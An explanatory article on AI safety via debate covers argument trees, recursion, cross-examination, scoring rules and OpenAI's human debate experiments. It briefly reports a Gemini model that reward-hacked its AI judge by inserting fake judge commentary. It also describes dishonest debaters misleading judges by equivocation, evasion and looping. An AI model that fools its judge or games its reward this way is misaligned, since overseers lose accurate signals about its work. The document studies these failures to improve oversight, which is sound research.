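# Argument Trees, Recursion and Verified Evidence in AI Debate Protocols

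## What the rules of a debate decide

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers then use the judge's verdict to train the systems or to check their answers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Later studies have tested it under many sets of rules, with mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say they do not try to reconcile those results fully because the rules, tasks and judges differ.

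The underlying problem is that a supervisor has to reward answers it cannot check. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. This encourages lazy and incorrect answers wherever the layperson can't tell the difference. Developers train language models in much the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. A second AI model can do the scoring instead. If the scorer, human or AI, cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training favours answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

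Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. All reward for correctness came from a judge, a smaller Gemini model that read each solution and voted on it. The reward kept climbing while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert commentary that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such commentary when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The researchers could see that accuracy was falling only because they had the reference answers, which a developer would lack in the cases that matter.

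### The 2018 proposal

Debate adds a second AI system with a reason to expose the first one's faults. In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favour whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. In training, copies of one model can play both sides.

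In one example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice objects that the passport needed for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

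The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a debater that opens with a false answer should expect an equally able opponent to find the flaw and win, so the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. The claim has some mathematical support. With perfect play and a judge limited to quick checks, a debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, meaning any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Human judges do not fit that description, and Irving and colleagues call the claim an empirical matter for each setting.

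To refute a lie, the honest debater (the one defending the correct answer without misleading) needs a turn after the lie, enough room to explain the flaw, a way to hold the opponent to its earlier statements, and facts the judge will believe. A protocol, the full set of rules, can grant or withhold each of these. Even in the small image-guessing experiment that accompanied the proposal for AI debate, making the dishonest side name its answer in advance raised the honest side's win rate from 74.4% to 88.9%.

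### A debate with hardly any rules

Suppose a hospital manager asks whether a triage rule introduced in June has shortened waits in the emergency department. The correct answer is no. Two debaters have the hospital's records, but the manager does not. One debater must argue for "no" and the other for "yes", and each gets two statements in free text.

The honest debater opens by saying that the average wait from June to August was 71 minutes, the same as the summer before. The opponent replies that the wait was 94 minutes in spring and fell to 71 once the rule began, that nurses report smoother handovers, and that waits fell markedly at a neighbouring hospital with the same rule. The honest debater answers that spring is always busier than summer, and that the neighbouring hospital hired four doctors in the same month. The opponent closes by saying that nobody has answered the nurses, who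 see the rule at work every day, and that last summer's figure came from an older way of counting that left out the longest waits.

That last claim is false, and the honest debater knows it but has no turn left to rebut it. The manager now has two accounts of last summer's figure, no records to check them against, and an unanswered point about nurses. The manager could understandably make the mistake of deciding for the opponent.

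A good deal of this happened because the debate had no rules for dividing the argument or choosing which part to pursue. The opponent could offer three supports at once, and the honest debater had to guess which of them the manager cared about. The comparison with last summer decides the question, but each side gave it only one sentence. Under the 2018 proposal, refuting one of an opponent's points is enough to win, whereas competitive debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. The manager could then have ignored the nurses, although Irving and colleagues suspected that judges would find this unintuitive. The AI company Anthropic described a different approach in a 2023 progress update. Its judges weighed one continuous transcript as a whole and did not have to look for a single decisive point. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle, but also expected that some questions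 would take enormous resources to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible to resolve.

Turn order also mattered. The opponent spoke last, so it could say something false without being challenged. Another honest statement would have exposed the falsehood, but the opponent would then have wanted a reply, and the manager would have had more to read, so the order of turns can't be settled without also settling the debate's length. Someone else also chose the debaters' answers. If the debaters had chosen for themselves, both might have said "no" and had nothing to argue about. Nobody checked the evidence either. If the manager's screen had shown the hospital's own note on how it counted waits last summer, the manager would have seen at once that the closing statement was false.

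### Argument trees and the judge's burden

An argument tree is a claim with the subclaims that support it, each supported in turn by further subclaims. In the hospital debate, the opponent's top claim is that the rule shortened waits. The subclaims about the spring figure, the nurses and the neighbouring hospital support it. The subclaim about the spring figure depends on two more, that both numbers are right and that spring and summer are comparable.

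If every claim in an argument tree rests on three others, there are 81 claims four levels below the top and 121 in all. A debate that follows one branch from top to bottom covers five of them. Irving and colleagues argue that this one path can be evidence about the whole tree if strong debaters chose it, just as a single game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

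They illustrate the point with prime numbers. In a small version of the example, a debater claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000 (there are 168) and must also give the count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 170, so at least one is wrong, and the other debater says which. The first debater then has to split that half in the same way, and after about ten halvings the dispute concerns a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. The hospital case has no such arithmetic, so nothing guarantees that the flaw in an argument about triage will lie wholly inside one branch, or that the manager will recognise it at the end of that branch.

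When a debate follows one branch, the judge doesn't have to read most of the tree. Judge burden is the text, time and skill a judge needs to reach a verdict, and researchers have measured parts of it in different ways. Barnes and colleagues set a target that judges should find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who already gave the correct answer 80% had to reach about 83% after another round to make up for the deduction.

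*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge must inspect, while letting the debaters write as much as they like. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge looks only there. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits, with 20 to read which step is in dispute and three to check it. The result shows how little a judge might have to read in principle, but it leaves out the work of understanding what the disputed step means, which is most of what the hospital manager would find hard.

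To save human time, Irving and colleagues also proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. This leaves less work for people, but the debaters may learn to exploit the model's errors.

### Consultancy, and what experiments measure

Testing whether an opponent helps the judge requires a condition without one. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy for this purpose. One expert, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge asks questions, with no opponent to argue back. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback in which the judge's approval does not indicate whether an answer is true. Later critics objected that forcing a consultant to defend wrong answers makes the baseline too easy to beat.

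In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, skilled human debaters argued over questions about stories the judges could not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When the language model GPT-4 argued in place of people, the difference disappeared.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges for an answer before and after the arguments. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and roughly half the judges started with a false belief about them. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6% with debate, but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is real, though 57.6% on a choice between two answers is still poor for a supervisor. Results for AI judges were mixed.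 GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance.

Debate can be used to train a model, with verdicts as rewards, and the trained model can then answer without debating. It can also be used only to help someone decide whether to accept an answer, in which case no model learns from the verdict.

For the second use, the natural measure is judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. Most experiments report it, including those aimed mainly at training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) state in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that they use it as a proxy because they did not train their debaters. Training experiments often have a proposer write a solution and a critic evaluate or attack it. These experiments can also measure proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's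 solutions that are correct, whatever the judge decides.

The two can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical proposer might answer 100 questions before training and 100 similar ones after it, while its critic learns to attack everything harshly.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 50 | 70 |
| Correct solutions the judge accepts | 45 | 40 |
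| Wrong solutions the judge rejects | 40 | 28 |
| Proposer accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy | 85% | 68% |

Suppose the critic talks the judge into rejecting 30 good solutions, lowering judge accuracy by 17 points. A correct solution still wins 57% of the time and a wrong one only 7%, so the proposer still has a strong incentive to be right. The research organisation Arcadia Alignment made the general point in 2026 that the judge's signal only needs to be informative on average for the proposer to improve. Something similar happened in a training experiment by Wells and colleagues. According to the 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. Judge accuracy can also rise while the proposer gets worse, because glaring mistakes are easy to judge.

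A proposer's win rate is a poor substitute for either measure. Arcadia Alignment took ten programming questions, generated up to 20 attempts at each, and selected the solutions a weak judge scored highest. As the number of attempts increased, the proposer won more often but was correct less often. Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy.

Judge accuracy can be misleading. On the second set of 100 questions in the table, a judge who accepted every solution without reading it would score 70%, two points higher than the judge who tried to evaluate them, but the proposer would learn nothing from those verdicts. Elasky and colleagues therefore score judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and average the two scores. For the same reason, the 2026 training experiments at Google DeepMind use a correlation between verdicts and truth.

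## OpenAI's human debate experiments, 2019–2020

When Irving and Amanda Askell wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), language models could not yet debate in ordinary language well enough to be worth judging, so they proposed putting people in every role. Two human debaters who know a subject stand in for the AI systems, and a layperson judges them. If a dishonest debater can regularly beat an honest one under some set of rules, there is little reason to trust those rules with a capable AI.

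OpenAI staff had already tried a few such debates on theoretical computer science. In one, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The judge had said too little for anyone to notice the misunderstanding, so the honest debater never corrected it. In another, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout and each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The judge picked the honest debater, as did several people who read the transcript afterwards. This is very little evidence, and Irving and Askell concluded only that the structure of a debate "matters a great deal". They also suspected that debate would correct a judge's mistakes if the judge's ability was above some threshold and make them worse if it was below, but they didn't know which side people were on.

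### From crowd workers to physics puzzles

A small OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans took up the work in the second half of 2019. Barnes and colleagues started with an almost unstructured format in which two debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters, roughly 60 words. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare the accuracy of their verdicts with two baselines. The easier baseline was people's accuracy before reading anything, and the harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong.

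The workers, even those who had passed a screening for ability, tried to finish as fast as possible, so a wrong verdict might just be the result of careless reading. The team switched to very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably, so careless judging could not have been the whole problem.

The team then dropped the baselines and adopted the target of over 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes. According to the theory behind debate, an honest debater can always steer towards the flaw in a false argument, so honesty should win almost every time. The team wanted participants to feel that the dishonest side was at a real disadvantage, not just a slight one. The target was also quicker to check, because a few failures are enough to suggest that a set of rules falls well short of 90%, whereas detecting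 a five-point improvement takes many hundreds of verdicts. But the change meant that the team no longer collected the figures that would show how much each new rule helped. Instead they held debates mostly among themselves, looked for a failure, described it as exactly as they could, wrote a rule against it and tried again.

The OpenAI team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles by Lewis Epstein that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. The team had also tried reading-comprehension questions, in which the debaters saw the full text and the judge saw a few quotations. They preferred physics because it forced judges to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, as people supervising a more knowledgeable AI would have to.

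Good questions were hard to find because smart, attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters had to be sure of the answer and able to explain it. A question about Slinky springs failed this test because none of the debaters or experimenters could convincingly explain why the spring behaves as it does, although videos show the behavior plainly. Other questions turned out to have a reasonable second answer, which the team noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest argument. The team wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". That is a sensible way to find faults, but the failure rate on questions chosen this way is weak evidence of how debate would do on ordinary ones.

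### Evasion and control of the framing

Several of the failures occurred in debates about the book's iceberg puzzle. An iceberg floats in each of three bathtubs that are full to the brim. One iceberg contains an air bubble, one a pocket of unfrozen water and one a railway spike. The question is what happens to the water level in each tub when the ice melts.

The first two tubs stay exactly full, and the level in the third drops. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so when ice melts, it fills exactly the space it had taken up in the water. The air bubble weighs almost nothing, so it makes no difference. The spike lowers the level because it sinks once the ice has melted and then displaces only its own volume, which is much less water than the ice had to displace to hold it up.

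This problem confuses people even when they have the solution. A Physics Forums user, neorich, had read the book's answer but objected that air has weight too, so the trapped air must push aside some water and then escape, and the level in the first tub should fall. A dishonest debater can exploit an unresolved objection like this.

In one free-text debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the opponent pretended not to know what "varying" meant, then asked why the bergs with air and with water should give the same result when their densities differ. The judge now had two unanswered questions to keep track of.

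Debaters often ignored their opponents' questions or complained that the questions were badly specified, and judges lost track of which objections the debaters had addressed. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words.

Barnes doubted that closer reading would solve the problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described a layperson listening to two physicists who each accuse the other of a mistake. However carefully the layperson listens, they don't know which accusation to follow up, but the physicists do, so it makes sense for the rules to use the physicists' knowledge. The team therefore replaced free text with structured rounds, in which the debaters set out claims, object to each other's, and spend the next round on one disputed objection. The judge decides the debate based on the final round.

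Opponents also did well when they controlled how everyone approached the problem, breaking it down in the wrong way and filling in the details with true claims. With the icebergs, for instance, an opponent could treat the puzzle as one about density. The iceberg with air inside is less dense than the one with water inside and floats higher, but neither fact determines what happens to the water level after melting. An honest debater who spent the whole debate attacking this framing seemed to do worse than one who presented a positive case and left the opponent to attack it. In response, the team had both debaters write at the same time, each building a case and attacking the other's.

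### When "the iceberg" changes meaning

Once debates had structured rounds, ambiguity became a much bigger problem. In one debate about an iceberg in a tub, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the berg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the tub overflows. "Its displacement" can mean at least two things here, even though the argument sounds like a simple chain of steps.

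Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms, so it must displace 900 litres of water to float. If 200 litres of trapped air lie below the waterline, the ice itself displaces only 700 litres. When the air escapes and water floods the hollow, the berg sinks until the ice displaces all 900 litres. The displacement of the ice alone has risen by 200 litres, but the displacement of the whole berg, including the air, and the water level are unchanged.

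The opponent can use whichever meaning helps at each step. If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the opponent says that "the iceberg" meant the ice, so the displacement does increase. If the honest debater accepts the increase but denies that the tub overflows, the opponent says that "the iceberg" meant everything, air included, and that an increase in its displacement would make the tub overflow. Both steps are defensible only if "the iceberg" changes meaning between them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under challenge. They also found other ambiguities in the same phrase. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after the air's own buoyancy, and "displacement" could include displaced air.

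The length limit made all this harder to sort out. In each round, a debater had 250 characters for the main claim and two to four supporting claims. With four supporting claims, that averages 50 characters each, and the phrase "the volume of water displaced by the ice and the trapped air together" takes 69. The honest debater could try to explain that the opponent had relied on one meaning earlier and was now defending another, but Barnes and colleagues' wording of that reply takes about 220 characters, nearly a full allowance for objections. The judge also had to follow the explanation, and in practice it didn't work reliably.

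Moving from round to round made changes in a phrase's meaning harder to notice. The judge was supposed to concentrate on the final round, where a phrase might look clear because the sentence that used it differently was two rounds earlier. The judge also could not rule against every vague debater, since the 250-character limit made honest debaters vague too. A higher limit would probably have fixed the iceberg debates, but it would not have removed the problem. Debate is meant for arguments too long for the judge to read in full, and some of the concepts in them will need more explanation than there is room for.

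The remedy was cross-examination. A debater questions a copy of the other debater, taken at the moment of the disputed statement, so the copy doesn't know which step is now under attack. If the copy always gives "the iceberg" the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

People can't be copied, so the human experiments had to approximate copying. Debaters discussed in advance how they would answer such questions. If an answer still came as a surprise, they could rewind the debate to the disputed statement and continue from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep rewinding forever. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help, but they had seen this only among people who were partly cooperating. An AI trained to win would have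 no reason to cooperate, although it would be easy to copy.

### The rules by December 2020

The team kept finding problems through 2020. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), list them with the remedies they had adopted, including these:

| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The opponent dodges questions and steers away from weak points | Structured rounds that narrow the debate to one disputed claim |
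| Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
| A phrase changes meaning under challenge | Cross-examination |
| An overconfident probability usually beats an accurate one | A scoring rule for probabilities |
| The honest debater knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false | Answers conditioned on earlier answers |
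| Judges are inattentive or reason poorly | A screening test |
| The wording of the original question is unclear | A question-definer |

They also added a question about whether a set of claims is misleading as a whole, and a small penalty for choosing where the debate goes next.

A judge who compares two answers doesn't have to decide whether each is true or false, which is hard for some claims. The standard example is "the king of France is bald", since France has no king. Comparing answers also helps a debater who is unsure, because "probably this, but possibly that" can be better than an unjustifiably confident answer.

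The drawback is that "better" depends on what the answer is for. Barnes told AXRP that teams in American policy debate, a student competition, can argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts of the topic. An AI debater could try the same. A rule might keep out some of these appeals, but Barnes didn't think all of them should be excluded, because people will also want to ask AI systems what they ought to do.

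When debaters state probabilities, training them to win can teach them to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the opponent says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the opponent wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed training debaters to maximise a score from a proper scoring rule, which gives honest estimates the best average score. Their rule measures, on a logarithmic scale, how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probability over the other's.

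With base-2 logarithms, the opponent gains log₂(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.03 points, when the claim is true and loses log₂(0.02/0.0001), or about 7.6 points, when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the opponent would gain about 3 points on the 98 true ones and lose about 15 on the two false ones.

In theory, the scoring rule removes the reward for exaggeration, but it works only if the judge can tell such small differences apart. Barnes and Christiano drew partial maps of honest arguments about the physics questions. The widest disagreement at any endpoint was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater. They thought it was probably unreasonable to expect this precision from judges.

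Conditioned answers deal with claims that depend on each other. An opponent might argue that A and B are both true, and that together they rule out the honest answer. The honest debater may be sure that A and B can't both be true without knowing which is false. If the honest debater gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the new rule, when one debater asks a series of questions, both debaters answer each one assuming that the asker's previous answers were correct. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if A is true, B has a 0% chance.

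Judge screening and the question-definer addressed faults in the experiment, not in debate itself. The team had recruited judges through Positly, a service that finds study participants, and got poor verdicts. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a short critical reasoning test and missed at least one question on a physics quiz. The quiz was much easier than the debate questions, so anyone who passed the screening could reason but would probably find the physics hard. Such judges are a fair stand-in for a competent supervisor who lacks expertise in the subject. They don't represent the general public, and the team's earlier trouble with crowd workers suggests that the difference matters.

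The question-definer answered the debaters' queries about what the original question meant, such as which simplifications to assume. This person knew no more physics than a judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer, but could read other problems from the same set to learn their usual assumptions. Without a question-definer, debaters could use up their limited space arguing about the puzzle's wording, and the researchers would learn little about debate.

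### Looking for people who could break the rules

In August 2020 Barnes advertised on the AI Alignment Forum for outsiders to play the dishonest side. She wanted people who were good at physics and deception and who believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face trained honest debaters, whom OpenAI offered $30 an hour for a commitment of at least five hours a week over at least two months. The questions were harder problems from *Thinking Physics* and some probability puzzles. Judges selected through Mechanical Turk would get five minutes for the final round. If the first testers failed to show that the rules could be beaten, the plan was to recruit more testers or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

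By December, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that the rules left one serious problem unsolved, that of obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. They reported no win rates for either side and no comparison of judge accuracy under the old and new rules.

Barnes later told AXRP that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work and that the team had not robustly demonstrated even the obfuscated-argument problem. Informal work by a few experts can still be enough to find faults in the rules, though. A single debate where someone escapes by redefining "the iceberg" shows that the rules permit it, and a capable AI could presumably learn to do the same.

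The case for the remedies is weaker. A small group wrote the rules, took part in many of the debates and decided whether each change had worked. Barnes argued both sides of at least one debate. Several rules also changed over the same period, so there is no way to tell how much structured rounds or cross-examination improved judge accuracy, if at all. Michael and colleagues describe the work as small-scale experiments on tricky questions, meant to explore the limits of debate under optimal play. They also point out that these debates, unlike their own, lacked evidence from a source and interaction with the judge.

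Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still presents cross-examination as a way to strengthen debate and calls for experiments with people to test whether human judges are good enough. Such experiments need more control than the OpenAI team had. In their 2026 study, for example, Carro and colleagues had each participant judge only one debate, so that nothing learned from one debate could affect a judge's verdict on another.

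## Recursing into one disputed subclaim

The structured rounds that the OpenAI team adopted depend on recursion. In each round, the debaters pick out one disputed subclaim, which becomes the only subject of the next round. They repeat this until the question is small enough for the judge to decide.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One AI system, the author, writes a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, looks for faults in it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces through the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can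 look up the installed version without understanding the rest of the program.

Here both sides cooperate in narrowing the dispute. In OpenAI's free-text debates, the opponent could decline to do so, so the 2020 rules made narrowing compulsory.

### The rules of a round

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The procedure in the writeup by Barnes and colleagues then runs as follows:

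1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each gives two to four supporting claims, and these must fit into 250 characters together with the claim or objection they support.
2. Both debaters write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can raise as many as fit into 250 characters, and can object to a single supporting claim or to the way the claims fit together.
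3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater either concedes or challenges every objection the other has raised. A debater who concedes an objection adds it to their own argument.
4. If there are any challenged objections and the depth limit is above zero, one of them becomes the subject of a new round. One debater defends the claim, the other defends the objection, and the depth limit falls by one.
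5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or the depth limit has reached zero, the judge decides. Barnes and colleagues call this arbitration.

The depth limit is the maximum number of times a debate may recurse. At arbitration, the judge receives the text of every round but should concentrate on the last one, using the earlier rounds to interpret its claims. The judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached than without it, and doesn't have to declare the claim true or false. Whoever wins that comparison wins the whole debate.

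A debater who challenges an objection may therefore lose the whole debate over it. Conceding lets an honest debater correct a small mistake. Suppose the honest debater in the hospital case wrote that last summer's average wait was 70 minutes, when it was 71. If the opponent objects, the honest debater can concede, and the comparison with last summer still stands. Without that option, the next round could be about this trivial error, and the honest debater could lose because of it.

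### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a count of prime numbers. The opponent claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The opponent has to overcount somewhere to defend nine, and it claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and the second round is about this pair of statements.

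The opponent now has to account for five primes up to 10. It says that two of them are "between 5 and 10", which leaves three up to 5. The count of three is correct (2, 3 and 5), so the honest debater disputes the other count, saying that only one prime lies between 5 and 10. The answer depends on whether "between" includes 5, so the honest debater asks in cross-examination. The opponent answers that it means more than 5 and at most 10, and the only prime in that range is 7.

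| Round | Opponent's claim | Honest debater's objection | Numbers in the disputed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 primes up to 20 | 8 primes | 20 |
| 2 | 5 primes up to 10 | 4 primes | 10 |
| 3 | 2 primes between 5 and 10 | 1 prime | 5 |

Neither side raises further objections in the third round, so the judge tests the five numbers from 6 to 10 to decide between "two" and "one". A judge could count the primes up to 20 unaided, but the same procedure would work for a range far too long to count, provided the honest debater knows at each split which part is wrong.

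### What the judge saves, and on what condition

In a tree with three subclaims under every claim and 81 endpoints four levels down, a recursive debate takes the judge to just one endpoint. Under the 2020 character limits, a round of two arguments and two sets of objections contains at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, if the debaters don't cross-examine each other. A path from the top claim to an endpoint takes five rounds, or about 850 words. A round on each of the tree's 121 claims would come to about 20,000 words, which would take well over an hour to read, compared with the ten minutes the judge was supposed to need.

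The saving grows quickly with depth. Raising the depth limit from four to ten adds only six rounds, or about 1,000 words, but increases the number of endpoints from 81 to 59,049. Irving and colleagues point out that even an argument that looks like one long chain of steps can be arranged as a tree. A debater states the conclusion of the first half of the chain, and the debate then moves into whichever half is disputed.

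Recursing into one subclaim is sound only if the honest debater can always tell which branch is false. Suppose the opponent's conclusion needs all 81 endpoints to be true and exactly one is false. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can reach it in four choices. One who knows only that the conclusion is wrong has to guess, with a one-in-three chance at each level and a one-in-81 chance overall. Otherwise, the debate ends on a true claim and the opponent wins.

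Repeating the debate doesn't fix the problem. With random guesses, it takes 242 debates to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, and checking all 81 endpoints would have been much less work for the judge. The obfuscated-argument problem concerns whether honest debaters often find themselves in this position with real arguments.

Under the 2020 rules, both sides present arguments and the debate can recurse into either one, so the honest debater must also be able to defend to a layperson, in 250 characters, every true claim it makes. This is easy in the primes example, but it was often difficult in the iceberg debates.

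### Who chooses the branch

Barnes and colleagues left open how to choose among several challenged objections. To be conservative, they let the malicious debater choose. If honest debaters could win even then, they could presumably win under any rule more favorable to them.

An opponent with this power will steer the debate toward whatever the honest debater finds hardest to explain. In the hospital case, suppose the honest debater objects that waits were just as short last summer and that the neighbouring hospital had hired four doctors. The hospital's own records would settle the first objection, but the honest debater has little evidence for the second. The opponent challenges both and sends the debate into the second. The honest debater would have done better to raise only the first. The opponent would then have to concede it or answer it, unless it could find something to attack in the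 honest debater's own argument. But the judge may take the honest debater's silence about the neighbouring hospital as agreement.

The rule makes a good stress test, but nobody could use it to supervise an AI system because the organisers would have to know which debater is malicious, in which case they wouldn't need the debate.

A practical rule for choosing where to recurse has to treat both debaters alike or give them roles that don't depend on who is right. In the 2018 version of the prime-counting game, one debater supplies the counts and the other always says which half is wrong. This suits a critic who can see the flaw. For cases in which the critic can't, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which one debater makes an argument, the other puts a probability on each subclaim, and the first then chooses where to recurse. Barnes and Christiano suggest a symmetrical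 rule in which both debaters propose a place to recurse and one proposal is picked at random. The honest debater's proposal is then picked about half the time, so if it needs four picks in a row to reach a flaw, it has about a one-in-16 chance of getting them.

A critic can also find a false claim by random sampling. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI researcher that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it, and claims that two-thirds do. If there is no such majority, at most half the papers support the assumption, so the AI has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. These make up at least a quarter of the two-thirds it counted as supportive. A critic who picks one paper at random from that two-thirds therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a false claim, whether there are 99 papers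 or 9,000.

With the same odds at each of four levels, the critic catches the lie at least once in 256 debates on average, which is few debates for a tree with about 96 million endpoints (99 subclaims under every claim). This gain comes from the claimed margin. If the AI researcher had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single misreported paper could overturn the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues let the critic win by showing that an argument is this delicate. The classic kind of argument, in which every subclaim must be true, is delicate in the same way, so random choice saves the judge no work on the tree with 81 endpoints.

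### Looping, and paying for the choice

Choosing between the debaters at random gives the opponent a new way to stall. Whenever it gets to pick, it can recurse again into a question the debate has already dealt with. Barnes and Christiano call this looping, and note that the debate could go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge can understand.

The delay can be long. Suppose the flaw is four levels down, a fair coin decides who chooses where the debate goes next, and the opponent always sends it back to the original question. The honest debater needs to win four tosses in a row, which takes 30 rounds on average. For a flaw ten levels down, the average is 2,046 rounds. A fixed depth limit would stop the debate sooner, but probably at the wrong place, leaving the judge to decide the broad question that the debate was supposed to break up.

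To remedy this, both debaters say at the end of each round whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to decide where the debate goes next. If only one is willing, that debater gives up that part of its score and chooses. If both are willing, one is selected at random. If neither is, the debate ends.

Looping then hurts the debater who does it. Suppose a win earns one point and each choice deducts 0.02. An opponent that sends the debate back to the start 30 times loses 0.6 points and is no closer to winning. It would lose less by letting the debate finish. The deduction also gives the debate a natural end, since both debaters will stop giving up points once they think another round won't change the verdict enough to justify the loss.

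The honest debater also loses points for each choice. If it needs ten choices to reach a flaw, it loses 0.2 points, which is worthwhile only if exposing the flaw raises its chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points. An honest debater with an 85% chance of winning would therefore stop, and the judge would still get 15% of such cases wrong. A lower penalty would fix this but would deter looping less. The opponent may also gain from looping if a long, repetitive transcript confuses the judge, in which case the penalty has to exceed that gain.

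### When every subclaim is true

In the prime-counting example, the opponent could have answered the question about "between" by saying that the range from 5 to 10 includes 5. Its claim of two primes in that range would then have been true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, and so would its claim of three primes up to 5. Adding the two counts 5 twice and gives five primes up to 10 instead of four, but there is no false subclaim to recurse into.

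Ordinary arguments often mislead this way. The opponent in the hospital debate could cite only the fall in waits since spring and the nurses' reports, all of which are true. If the honest debater were allowed to dispute only individual claims, it would have nothing to dispute.

The early 2020 rules allowed objections to the structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano later added a question for such objections to every argument, which they call the meta-debate question: "given the questions and answers provided in this round ..." Because it is a question like the others, the debate can recurse into it.

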